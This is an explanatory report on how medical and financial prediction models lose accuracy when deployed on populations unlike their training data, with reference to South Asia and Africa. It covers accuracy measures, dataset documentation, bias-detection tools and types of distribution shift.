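# When models trained on one population's data are deployed to another: medical and financial AI in South Asia and Africa

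## What does it mean to use a model on a population it was not trained on?

A predictive model is a computer program that turns facts about a person into a score. It might use a chest X-ray to score the likelihood of tuberculosis, or two years of mobile-phone payments to score the likelihood that the person will default on a loan. Developers train the model on the records of people whose outcomes they already know, adjusting the program until its scores match those outcomes as closely as possible. A hospital or a lender then runs the finished model on new people, whose outcomes nobody knows yet.

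A model's *training population* is the people whose records it learned from, together with the equipment and institutions that produced those records. Its *deployment population* is the people on whom a clinic or lender uses it, and they may not resemble the training population. Many medical and financial systems now running in South Asia and Africa learned mostly from a few *data-rich populations*, such as those of the United States, Western Europe and China, which supply a large share of the records developers train on. Accuracy sometimes falls when a model moves to a new population, but some studies find no gap. Hospitals and medical researchers have published far more measurements than lenders have. Where nobody has run a needed experiment in South Asia or Africa, the evidence has to come from other regions, including an early result from the north of England.

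### A diagnostic program from Leeds

In the early 1970s the surgeon Tim de Dombal and colleagues at the University of Leeds built a program to diagnose acute abdominal pain, meaning pain that has come on within the past week and may need an emergency operation. The program used Bayes's theorem, a rule for revising a probability as evidence comes in. For each disease on a short list, it started from how common the disease had been among earlier patients. It then multiplied that figure by how often patients with the disease had shown each finding the doctor had written down:

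P(disease | findings) ∝ P(disease) × P(finding 1 | disease) × P(finding 2 | disease) × …

The program's diagnosis was the disease with the highest result. Multiplying the numbers is a simplification, because it assumes that the findings are unrelated to one another within each disease. Every number on the right-hand side came from counting past patients.

During 1971 the team ran the program alongside the surgeons on 304 patients at the General Infirmary in Leeds. Registrars, who are surgeons partway through specialist training, supplied the findings, and the surgeons did not see the program's answer. The program's first choice matched the final diagnosis in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%. The team counted the program as wrong for two patients whose findings the doctors could not agree on and for eight whose conditions, such as a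 bleeding ovarian cyst, were not on its list. Without those ten, its accuracy would have been 94.9%.

In 1976 de Dombal's group tried the program with researchers at Bispebjerg Hospital in Copenhagen, and accuracy dropped to 65%. That figure comes from later accounts. Lilford, who had worked with de Dombal in Leeds, gives it in *A Fascinating and Perceptive Slant on ‘Big Data’, Machine Learning*, citing a 1976 book chapter by Bjerregaard and colleagues. Lea and Jones give the same number in a 2024 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which the medical blogger A Country Doctor quotes at length in *Algorithms May Not Work on Diverse Populations in All Cultures*.

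Lea and Jones rule out the hardware and the software and attribute the fall to the data. Pancreatitis took a different form in the two cities, possibly because people drank differently. The hospitals also defined "acute abdomen" differently, so the Copenhagen patients included people with salpingitis (infection of the fallopian tubes) or urolithiasis (stones in the urinary tract), whom the Leeds records left out. A program with no frequencies for urinary stones cannot diagnose them, so each such patient would count as an error. People in the two cities also described their pain differently. The frequencies from Leeds were therefore wrong for Copenhagen, though in the passage that A Country Doctor reproduces, Lea and Jones do not say how much of the 27-point fall each cause explains.

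### What the word "population" covers

"Population" here means more than ancestry or nationality. Bodies and diseases differ between places, as the pancreatitis patients did, but much of a model's data depends on other things, all of which can also change when the model is used somewhere new. Researchers use the term *dataset shift* for any difference between the data used to build a model and the data it is used on.

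Some differences in the data come from equipment. An X-ray model depends on the machine that took the picture, and a lending model may depend on the type of phone the customer owns. The Leeds program relied instead on the doctor who questioned and examined the patient. Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986) tested a later version in eight British hospitals and reported in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* that the results fell short of the original ones. They called this understandable because registrars had taken part in the first study and more junior doctors in theirs.

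Populations can also differ because of how people enter the data. The 304 patients of 1971 had all been admitted to a surgical ward. *Diagnosis of acute abdominal pain in the accident and emergency department* (Wilson, Wilson and colleagues, 1977) covers an earlier step at the same hospital, the emergency entrance, where 1,537 people came in with supposed acute abdominal pain over 13 months. The study excluded 341 of them because their pain had lasted more than a week, was incidental to another condition, or had gone by the time they attended. Hospitals also differ in whom they admit. Adams and colleagues found that, before the computer was introduced, the General Infirmary admitted 75.0% of emergency patients whose pain turned out to have no identifiable cause, while Whipps Cross Hospital in London admitted 28.8%. A model trained on ward patients at one of these hospitals would therefore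 be used on a different selection of people at the other, even if there were no biological differences between the patients. Lenders' records are also selective, because they describe people who applied for a loan and got one.

Record-keeping also differs between places. Which cases counted as "acute abdomen" was a filing convention, and so is whether a borrower is in default after 30 or 90 days of missed payments. A model trained under one convention still applies it in places that use another.

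A model's score affects people only through what someone does with it, and that also differs between places. *From bedside to bench* (Si, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers should treat a medical model as one component of a larger intervention, which includes the staff, the software and the decisions that follow from its output. For example, a model that accurately predicts psychosis may do little to prevent the illness, because effective preventive treatments are in short supply. The same reasoning applies to a tuberculosis flag in a district with no confirmatory test, or a good credit score in a town with no lender.

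National borders are therefore a rough guide to whether a population differs from the one a model was trained on. Two hospitals in the same Indian city may differ in most of these ways. A private clinic in Lagos may have the same type of scanner and the same referral patterns as one in London.

### Measures of accuracy

Overall accuracy, the share of answers that are right, suits a program that picks one disease from a list, but it is a poor measure of a model that has to find a few people with a condition among many without it. Suppose 1,000 people visit a clinic and 100 of them have a disease. The *prevalence*, the share of a population that has the condition, is 10%. If a model flags 90% of the people who have the disease and clears 70% of those who don't, its *sensitivity* is 90% and its *specificity* is 70%.

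| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 270 | 360 |
| Cleared | 10 | 630 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The model catches 90 ill people and misses 10. It also flags 270 of the 900 healthy people, or 30%. The clinic therefore calls back 360 people, of whom only 90 are ill. This makes the *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the condition, 25%, and it would be lower if the disease were rarer. Overall accuracy is 72%, less than the 90% a clinic would get by clearing everybody and missing all 100 ill people.

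Most models produce a score, and somebody has to choose the *threshold* above which it counts as positive. At a higher threshold the same model might have a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. The clinic would then get 70 true alarms and 90 false ones, a positive predictive value of 44%, and would miss 30 patients instead of 10. Which threshold is better depends on how much harm a missed case does and how many follow-up tests are available. A lender makes the same kind of choice when it decides how much risk of default to accept. So two studies can report quite different sensitivities for the same model only because they used different thresholds.

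The *AUC* (some papers write AUROC) does not require that choice. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case scores higher than a randomly chosen non-case; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 1,000 people above form 100 × 900 = 90,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy person. If there are no ties, an AUC of 0.85 means that the ill person has the higher score in 76,500 of those pairs. Because the AUC depends only on ranking, it can be unaffected by a fault that matters in practice. If a different make of X-ray machine raised every score by the same amount, the AUC would not change, but a fixed threshold would flag more people, both ill and healthy.

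*Calibration* is agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 borrowers a 10% risk of default, about 20 should default. If 40 do, the true risk is twice the prediction, and a lender that set its interest rate by the model will lose money even if the model ranked the borrowers well. *Recalibration*, a common repair, adjusts a model's scores to local frequencies without retraining it. Si and colleagues warn that a medical tool from a single locality may need recalibration, or a fuller update, before it is fit for use elsewhere.

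All these figures depend on a *reference standard*, the test or judgement that researchers take as the truth when they score a model. In Leeds it was usually what the surgeon found at operation, but for 149 of the 304 patients it was the label "non-specific abdominal pain", which mostly meant that doctors had found no cause. Reference standards also vary with resources. If researchers use a laboratory test at home and one radiologist's opinion abroad, the model's measured accuracy can change while its actual performance stays the same. In lending the reference standard is normally repayment, which a lender can observe only for people it lent to, so nobody can check directly whether rejecting an applicant was a mistake.

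### Three questions about a model in a new place

Someone who asks whether a model "works" in a new place may have any of these in mind:

- Is the model less accurate here than it was at home?
- Is it less accurate for some groups here than for others?
- Is it worse than the care or the lending decision it replaces?

The answers can conflict, as in the eight-hospital trial. Adams and colleagues, including de Dombal, studied 16,737 patients, 4,075 before the computers arrived and 12,662 after. The program's first choice was right in 68.2% of the 5,739 cases where doctors used it and the final diagnosis was known, far below the 91.8% of 1971. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of distance, because two of the eight hospitals were in Leeds, the doctors were more junior, and the program now drew on 6,000 patients from 13 countries. Still, anyone who had bought the program because of the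 1971 figure would have been disappointed.

However, patients seem to have been better off. The first doctor to see each patient diagnosed correctly 45.6% of the time before the program was introduced and 65.3% afterwards. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths fell from 1.20% to 0.92%, a difference that chance could easily explain.

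It is less clear how much of this was due to the computer. In four of the hospitals, the researchers gave different groups of doctors different parts of the package. Accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7% among doctors who had only a structured paper form, which prompted them to ask every patient the same questions. With both the form and the computer, it reached 64.8%. Adams and colleagues concluded that the two contributed about equally. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Sutton, 1989) was more critical, calling the computer less accurate than clinicians and faulting poor trial design and selective reporting. It attributed much of the benefit to the forms and to feedback on doctors' performance. Later the same year, *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989) reported that a program for the same complaint was right only 48–59% of the time in 6,962 cases at three Scottish hospitals. The dispute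 is partly about whether the program should have to outperform unaided doctors or meet the harder standard of outperforming doctors with a good form, which costs almost nothing.

None of these overall percentages show whether the program served some patients worse than others. For example, a model might have a sensitivity of 92% for a group that makes up four-fifths of a clinic's patients and 70% for the group that makes up the rest. If the disease is equally common in both groups, overall sensitivity is 87.6%. A buyer who had read a figure of 90% in the developer's brochure would see nothing wrong, even though the model would miss cases in the smaller group at nearly four times the rate. Detecting this requires reporting results for each *subgroup*, a part of the deployment population such as women, older people or speakers of a particular language. Si and colleagues note that medical tools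 built for the general population often do less well in particular subgroups.

Each question needs its own comparison: the model's results where it was developed, its results for other people in the same place, or the decisions that staff would have made without it. The last of these varies most from place to place. An X-ray model that is somewhat less accurate in a rural district than in the city where its developers tested it may still be a large improvement if the district has no radiologist, but it may make diagnosis worse if it replaces a competent one. For a lender, the alternative might be a loan officer's judgement, an older scorecard, or no loan.

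## Whose data are these models trained on, and can a buyer find out?

A hospital or lender considering a model has its own patients' or customers' records but not the records the model was trained on, so it depends on what the developer discloses to compare the two populations. Researchers have measured where the records used to train medical models come from and how often developers disclose this for a particular product.

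### Where the records come from

The broadest count covers research from 2019 and comes from *Sources of bias in artificial intelligence that perpetuate healthcare disparities* (Celi, Cellini and colleagues, 2022). The researchers searched PubMed, an index of medical research, and used a trained classifier to pick out 7,314 papers that applied AI to clinical questions. They drew two random samples of 300 papers and looked up the country of each paper's database. Of the 505 papers that named a source, 40.8% used data from the United States, 13.7% from China, 6.7% from Britain and 5.7% from Germany. Seven papers used South Asian data (five from India, one each from Bangladesh and Pakistan) and two used African data, from Zambia and South Africa. Those nine papers are under 2% of the 505, though about two-fifths of the world's people live in South Asia and Africa.

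The percentages are less precise than their decimal places suggest. The American share was 48.8% in one sample and 32.7% in the other, a larger difference than two random samples from the same list should produce. One sample also lists four databases from North Korea, probably a mistake for South Korea. Neither problem could bring nine papers close to a proportionate share. The count also gives every paper equal weight, whether it used fifty patients or fifty thousand, and many of the models in those papers never became products.

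Public collections of medical images show a similar pattern. *A global review of publicly available datasets for ophthalmological imaging* (Khan, Liu and colleagues, 2020) found 94 sets of eye images that anyone could download, containing 507,724 images. Europe supplied 34 of the sets and North America 16. Four came from South Asia and one from sub-Saharan Africa. Another nine came from North Africa and the Middle East, which the review treated as one region, and 13 had no stated country. The median set had 50 patients, and the three largest sets supplied over half of the images. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* (2026) cites a 2023 review of 110 datasets of brain and body MRI scans, none of which came from a low- or middle-income country.

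*Themed Challenges to Solve Data Scarcity in Africa* (Yakubu, Anazodo and colleagues, 2025) gives practical reasons for the shortage. Private clinics own nearly all of Africa's imaging equipment, so few universities or public hospitals have scans to share. Power cuts break the scanners, many sites have no central archive for images, and local databases follow no common format. The African Neuroimaging Archive already pools brain scans from clinics across the continent, and a 2023 competition called BraTS-Africa invited researchers to build software for outlining brain tumours in patients from sub-Saharan Africa. Yakubu and colleagues propose more competitions, with prizes for the clinicians who submit the best-documented data.

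A more recent count covers where researchers test medical AI. In *The Clinical Trial Pipeline Reveals the Next Wave of Artificial Intelligence*, Rokach (2026) identified 8,532 AI trials registered as of the end of April 2026 on ClinicalTrials.gov, an American registry open to trials from any country. Western Europe had 33% of them, North America 27%, East Asia 21%, Africa 2.2% (fewer than 200 trials) and South Asia 1.0% (fewer than 100). Rokach used language models for most of the sorting. The count also misses trials that appear only in other registries, such as India's national one, so the real South Asian number is probably higher. These figures can't show a trend from 2019 to 2026, because a trial's location shows where a model is being tested, which may have nothing to do with where its training data came from.

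### Documents that describe a dataset or a model

A buyer can learn little about a particular product from regional shares. To provide that information, researchers have proposed standard documents to accompany a dataset or model. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed *datasheets for datasets* in 2018, borrowing the idea from electronics, where components come with a sheet listing their operating limits. A datasheet lists questions under seven headings, and the people who built the dataset answer them in prose. The table shows the headings with answers for an invented set of retinal photographs. Developers use such photographs to train software that detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the back of the eye caused by diabetes.

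| Heading | What it covers | Entry for the invented dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Who built the dataset, why, and who paid | A university hospital built it with a government grant, to train software that refers patients with diabetic retinopathy |
| Composition | What the records are, how many there are, whom they describe and what is missing | 24,000 photographs of 12,000 adults with diabetes, 6% of whom have disease that needs referral. Ethnicity on record for 8,500: 7,820 white, 425 South Asian, 85 Black, 170 other |
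| Collection process | Where, when and how staff gathered the records | Nine screening clinics in England and Germany, 2015–2019. One make of tabletop camera, with eye drops to widen the pupil |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | What the builders removed or changed, and who decided the right answers | Staff removed 1,900 blurred photographs, mostly of eyes with cataract. One trained grader labelled each of the rest |
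| Uses | What the data suit and what they don't | Suitable for adult screening with tabletop cameras. Nobody has tried handheld cameras |
| Distribution | Who may have the data, and on what terms | Free to researchers; companies need a licence |
| Maintenance | Who corrects errors, and whether the dataset will grow | The hospital corrects errors once a year and has added no patients since 2019 |

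A buyer in Lagos would learn that the training dataset included 85 patients recorded as Black, and a buyer in Dhaka would learn that it included 425 South Asian patients, all of whom attended clinics in Europe. If disease was equally common in every group, about five of the Black patients and 25 of the South Asian patients needed referral. Both buyers would also see that the dataset's builders excluded blurred photographs. Cataracts blur these photographs, so in a city where many older patients have untreated cataracts, the software would have to assess a kind of image it was never trained on. A buyer who planned to send health workers out with handheld cameras would most need to read the entry under "Uses".

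Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed *model cards* in 2019 to describe the finished model. A card begins with details such as the model's developer, version and date, followed by its intended uses and any uses the developer advises against. The "factors" section lists the groups, instruments and settings that might affect performance, and "metrics" gives the measures of accuracy and the thresholds. The card then describes the evaluation and training data, and reports results for each factor, alone and in combination. It ends with ethical considerations and caveats. For the retinal software, a useful card would give sensitivity and specificity at the threshold the product uses, separately for each camera and each group of patients. However, the proposal allows for developers who may be unable to share much about the training data, so a card can follow the format and still tell a buyer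 only part of what they need to know about whose data the model was trained on.

In 2022, Negar Rostamzadeh and colleagues introduced *Healthsheets*, which adapt the datasheet to medical records. The added questions cover the dataset's versions, how staff collected demographic information, who was able to take part, and how much the labels depended on judgement. In the invented dataset, for instance, it would matter whether patients stated their own ethnicity or a receptionist guessed it.

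Arora, Alderman and colleagues (2023), in *The value of standards for health datasets in artificial intelligence-based applications*, reviewed the academic literature from 2015 onwards. They found one publication on standards for health datasets from 2015 and a steep rise after 2018. An international project called STANDING Together tried to agree on a common set of standards. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*, report that 194 participants from 25 countries voted on 32 draft items over several rounds and ended with 29 recommendations.

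Eighteen of the 29 recommendations are for people who compile datasets, as Laws and Cockburn (2025) explain in *Data Fit for Health Equity*. They cover what the dataset contains, why it was created, how to get access, where the records came from, and whether the compilers sampled them or merged older datasets. They also cover changes over time, which groups of people are included, possible sources of bias, ethics, governance and patient involvement. The other 11 ask developers who use the data to identify groups who already have worse health outcomes related to the model's purpose, and to examine how the model might affect them. The recommendations do not name race or ethnicity, because the categories that matter differ between countries. Compilers who cannot supply an item should say so and explain why. Alderman and colleagues want readers to treat missing information as a limitation, so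 a buyer has reason to ask about anything left out.

### How often developers disclose these facts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes summaries of the evidence behind the medical devices it clears, and a buyer in any country can read them. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviews the summaries for 691 AI devices cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. Of these summaries, 660 (95.5%) contained no demographic data about the patients studied, 564 did not state the number of sites, and 368 did not state how many people or records the study used. Only 60 gave results separately for any group of patients, and 17 of those did so by race or ethnicity.

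Disclosure has improved. Lin and colleagues found separate results for groups in 11 of the 437 summaries from before 2021, and in 49 of the 254 from 2021 onwards. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) examined the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024. The summaries for 77 of them (45.8%) gave patients' sex or their race or ethnicity, most often sex. Race or ethnicity appeared in 26 summaries (15.5%), compared with 3.6% in an earlier review of devices from 1995 to 2023.

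Even the better summaries would not give a buyer in South Asia or Africa enough detail. Almarie and colleagues recorded race as White, Black, Asian or Other, and a group of "Asian" patients might all come from Seoul or California. The earlier review's 3.6% also referred to the patients on whom companies had validated their devices, so a summary can describe its test patients fully and omit the training population. Meanwhile, the number of products keeps growing. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (2025) reports 903 AI devices on the FDA's list by the end of August 2024, and *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) reports a later total of 1,357.

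Journal articles are the other public source, and they contain more about patients than the summaries do. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 545 validation studies published up to November 2024, covering 252 commercial radiology products. Of these studies, 392 broke down their patients by sex, age, or race and ethnicity. Only 77 also gave the product's results for each group, and only eight did so for race or ethnicity. Newer studies were slightly more likely to describe their patients but no more likely to give results by group. Manufacturer funding made no detectable difference.

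*Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software* (2026) found no published results by age, sex or ethnicity for any of 20 products in Japan. Three had results for different makes of scanner. One program for finding lung nodules had a sensitivity of 65% on General Electric machines and 69% on Canon machines. A hospital could use these figures straight away because it knows which scanner it owns.

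All these figures concern medicine. Researchers can count medical disclosures because regulators publish a document for each product. The FDA does not review credit scores or identity checks, and none of these studies measured how often vendors of these products disclose a training population. A bank in Lagos can still ask a vendor for a datasheet and a model card, because neither format is specific to medicine. If the vendor refuses, the bank cannot tell from the medical figures whether that is unusual.

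### Does documentation help?

Documentation protects patients or borrowers only if the people who compile data fill it in, buyers read it, and some buyers choose differently as a result. Compilers often leave it incomplete. Khan and colleagues found that 85% of the eye-image datasets came with the make of the camera, but only 15% came with the rules for including patients, and 74% had no demographic information. Laws and Cockburn, who support the STANDING Together recommendations, write that adoption still needs work, that compilers lack supporting tools such as documentation standards, and that following the recommendations in full may be expensive for health systems already short of money.

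Developers have also used poorly documented datasets. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review of the COVID-19 datasets that AI developers reused most often, which found major documentation gaps in more than three-quarters of them. Developers may have had little choice during the pandemic.

There is some evidence of demand for the second step. *From resistance to reliance* (2026) interviewed 18 radiologists, nine of whom wanted to know which patients' data a product had been trained on. Participants also suggested that a model trained on similar patients, or in the same type of hospital, would probably work better. These are stated preferences, and the other nine radiologists did not raise the matter. The interviews do not show whether radiologists would read a seven-part datasheet, or whether their hospitals would buy a different product after reading one. An experiment could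 test this by giving some purchasing committees a datasheet with each product, giving others none, and comparing what they choose. Without such a result, the case for datasheets rests on their usefulness to buyers who already intend to ask questions, like the two buyers of the invented retinal software.

Such a buyer would still face a limit that better paperwork cannot remove. A complete and honest datasheet describes the people in the data, so it contains no information about how the model performs on people who are absent from them. The same problem is nearly as bad for groups that are present in small numbers. Walston and colleagues give a formula for the lowest sensitivity a group could have, given the overall figure:

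lowest possible sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *S*) / *x*

Here *S* is the overall sensitivity and *x* is the group's share of the patients with the condition. The formula assumes the worst case, in which every patient the model missed belonged to that group. For a chest X-ray product with an overall sensitivity of 84%, tested on patients of whom 47% were women, sensitivity for women could be as low as 66%. If a group makes up 10% of the cases, the model could miss every one of them and still have an overall sensitivity of 90%. The formula is undefined when *x* is zero.

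Some models trained without local data do as well in a new country as they did at home, so a buyer who rejected every such model would turn away some that work. To find out whether a particular model works, somebody has to test it on local people.

### A tool for finding hidden bias in training data

A datasheet contains only what its compilers noticed. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the FDA have built a tool, G-AUDIT, that searches a dataset for problems the compilers may have missed. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, and *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported that a journal published the work in July 2026.

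The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* (2026) describes a tool that looks for possible *shortcuts*, features that go with a diagnosis in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. The article's example is a set of skin photographs from two clinics, one of which specialised in cancer. The cancer clinic used a different camera and often laid a ruler beside the growth. A model trained on photographs from both clinics could learn to associate rulers with cancer, and would then misjudge a patient who sent in a picture taken with a phone.

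G-AUDIT calculates two numbers for each attribute on record, such as the patient's age, the clinic or the year. The first, *utility*, measures how much the attribute reveals about the diagnosis:

utility = H(diagnosis) − H(diagnosis | attribute)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If 30% of the growths are malignant at every clinic, knowing the clinic removes no uncertainty, so its utility is zero. If one clinic has all the malignant growths and the other has none, knowing the clinic determines the diagnosis.

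The second number, *detectability*, measures whether a model could infer the attribute from the image or record itself. The researchers train a separate model to predict the attribute on most of the data, test it on the rest, and repeat this until they have tested every record. For images, they do this separately for each diagnosis, so that the model can't infer the attribute from signs of the disease. An attribute that scores high on both measures is a possible shortcut.

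Drenkow and colleagues tried this on 25,331 photographs of skin growths. The attributes with the highest combined scores were the image's height, its width and the year of collection, which probably reflect the camera or clinic that produced the image. They were still detectable after the team resized every photograph to the same dimensions. To estimate the possible damage, the researchers planted an artificial mark that was about as informative as these attributes, trained a model, and then tested it on images where the mark pointed to the wrong diagnosis. In this deliberate worst case, the AUC fell by about 0.2, a much larger drop than a clinic should expect.

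Researchers examined 5,201 passages from medical notes, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical department was more informative about the label than the patient's race or sex. In 34,386 intensive-care records, many of the most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. These gaps depend on staff habits, which may be quite different in another hospital.

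An expert has to judge whether an attribute that the tool flags is a shortcut or a real sign of disease. Whoever runs the tool also needs the training data, so it will usually be the developer or a regulator with the power to demand the data, and seldom the buyer. The tool can test only attributes that a dataset's compilers recorded, so it cannot answer questions about age, sex or ethnicity for most of the eye-image datasets.

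A buyer in Lagos or Dhaka could also easily misread a low score. Skin colour had a utility of 0.000 in the skin photographs, so it revealed almost nothing about which growths in that dataset were malignant. A model trained on those photographs could still fail on dark skin. An attribute that never varies always has a utility of zero, so a dataset with no Nigerian patients would show no sign of a problem with nationality.

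## Why does a model become less accurate when the population changes?

Every record a model learns from pairs some inputs, *x*, such as the pixels of a chest X-ray, with an outcome, *y*, such as tuberculosis. The joint distribution, p(x, y), gives the frequency of each combination in a population. It splits into two factors in either of two ways:

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y)

On the left, p(x) is how common each set of inputs is, and p(y | x) is how often people with those inputs have the outcome. On the right, p(y) is the prevalence, and p(x | y) describes the inputs of people who share an outcome, such as the X-rays of tuberculosis patients. Both splits hold for any population. They are useful because moving to a new population may change one factor but not the other.

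In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes and p(y | x) stays the same. In *prevalence shift*, the frequency of the outcome, p(y), changes and p(x | y) stays the same. In *concept shift*, the relation between inputs and outcome changes, so people with identical inputs have different chances of the outcome in the two places. Prevalence shift also alters p(y | x), by Bayes's theorem, so a change in p(y | x) is evidence of concept shift only when the change in prevalence doesn't explain it.

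| Type | Medical example | Financial example |
|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | A heart-risk model built on people in their sixties goes to a clinic with younger patients. At any given age and blood pressure, the risk is the same | A lender to salaried staff starts lending to market traders. Traders and staff with the same income and debts default equally often |
| Prevalence shift | Tuberculosis is rarer in the new district, but it looks the same on an X-ray | Fewer applicants at the new bank use forged identity papers, but the forgeries look the same |
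| Concept shift | South Asian adults tend to develop diabetes at a lower body-mass index than Europeans, so the same index carries a higher risk | Borrowers who often change SIM cards are dodging debt collectors in one country and looking for cheaper calls in another |

The financial examples are illustrations, because researchers have studied these shifts mostly in images. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) noted that researchers had done little work on tables of facts about people, which are used for both credit scores and many diagnoses. According to *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024), the problem is usually covariate shift in images and concept shift in tables, because tables leave out factors that affect the outcome. For example, two borrowers with the same recorded income may differ in whether a relative would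 cover a missed payment. That paper's tests used American survey records, not loan data.

### The same model where the disease is rarer

The clinic described earlier had 1,000 visitors, a prevalence of 10%, and a model with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%. A quarter of the people it flagged were ill. Suppose another clinic installs the same model where the prevalence is 2%, and both sensitivity and specificity hold:

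| | Ill | Not ill | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 294 | 312 |
| Cleared | 2 | 686 | 688 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The positive predictive value is now 18 / 312, or 5.8%. The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Staff who used to see three false alarms for every true one now see about 16, although the model has not changed. But negative results have become more reliable, as the share of people who test negative but are ill has fallen from 1.6% to 0.3%.

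Calibration also fails. If the model was well calibrated in the original population, a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of about 16% in the new clinic. The AUC doesn't change, and the old threshold still gives the same sensitivity and specificity. But the clinic may no longer want to use that threshold, because it now requires 312 follow-up tests to find 18 patients.

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, tested the effect of changing class frequencies in 30 medical imaging tasks. They set aside part of each dataset and resampled it so that the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew as the frequencies moved away from those in the development data. Without recalibration, overall accuracy changed by up to 18 percentage points, while the AUC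 remained reliable. Few developers seem to prepare for this. Of 53 studies that had used the same data, only one mentioned recalibration.

The frequency of a finding differs between real datasets by as much as it did in that experiment. *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports how often findings appear in six public sets of chest X-rays. An enlarged heart appears in 2.5% of images in a set from Bethesda, Maryland, and in 22.6% of those in a set from Hanoi. These percentages also depend on who gets an X-ray and who labels it, so they are not the rates of heart disease in the two cities.

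### Diagnoses and forecasts go wrong differently

Whether p(x | y) or p(y | x) is the stable factor depends on whether y causes x or x causes y. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would change if somebody edited the picture. Retouching a photograph of a mole would not change the biopsy result, so the disease causes the picture. Retouching could change a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph, so when that opinion is the label, the picture causes the label.

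When a disease causes the features seen in a medical image, a change in how common the disease is should not change p(x | y), the distribution of images given disease status. In forecasting, the inputs usually contribute to the outcome instead. For example, age and blood pressure contribute to a later heart attack, so a change in who attends the clinic should not change p(y | x), the probability of a heart attack given age and blood pressure.

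van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, works out what this does to the measures. Sensitivity depends only on the ill and specificity only on the healthy, so a different ratio of ill to healthy moves neither of them, nor the AUC. A diagnostic model that moves should therefore keep its AUC and lose its calibration. A forecasting model should keep its calibration, but its AUC may go up or down.

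A model's AUC can fall in a new population even when its predicted risks are still correct. Suppose a lender's model gives every applicant exactly the right risk of default. At home, half the applicants have a risk of 5% and half a risk of 45%, and the AUC is 0.77. In a new country, half have a risk of 20% and half a risk of 30%, and the AUC is 0.57. In both countries, 25% of applicants default, but the new applicants' risks are closer together, which makes them harder to rank. A tester who looked only at the AUC could wrongly reject the model.

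The theory has some support from 1,170 external validations of heart-disease models. The change in AUC had about eight times as much variance for forecasting models as for diagnostic ones. But only 16 of those validations were of diagnostic models, and van Amsterdam could not test the prediction about calibration with these data. Reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity vary with prevalence, which the simple theory rules out. One likely reason is that clinics where a disease is more common often see more advanced cases, which are easier to detect.

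According to Castro and colleagues, a model stays accurate under covariate shift only if its training data included the kinds of people it is now used on. A model trained only on adults, for example, is not guaranteed to score children accurately.

### Equipment and image quality

Castro and colleagues use the term *acquisition shift* for a change in images caused by the machine rather than the patients. Such a shift can make a fixed threshold too high or too low without changing the AUC, as with the X-ray machine that raised every score.

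In *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023), Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues trained a breast-cancer model and chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on one make of scanner. When they ran it on three other makes, the AUC carried over, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity changed. On an Italian-made scanner, the two added up to only about 1.30, where random guessing gives 1. Realigning the scores, without using any diagnoses from the new scanner, raised the sum to 1.65. The Italian-made scanner's images came from Hungary and the original ones from Britain, so the patients differed as well as the machines. But the balance also shifted suddenly when the researchers simulated a software update that sharpened the images from a single scanner, with the hospital, machine and population unchanged.

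Sometimes the problem goes beyond the threshold. *A systematic evaluation of grayscale conversion methods for mitigating color variation* tested software that grades abnormal cells on microscope slides. On images from a second make of slide scanner, the software's F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, fell from 0.71 to 0.39 for moderate abnormality and from 0.44 to 0.14 for severe. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* treats a new scanner model as a major change that calls for comprehensive re-validation.

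A tester who has the patients' diagnoses would usually see sensitivity and specificity move in opposite directions at the old threshold. If the images are blurred or dark enough to hide the disease, the AUC falls as well. The same can happen when a bank's identity check compares a selfie with a photograph on a card. A cheap phone camera may lower every match score, so the bank turns away more genuine customers.

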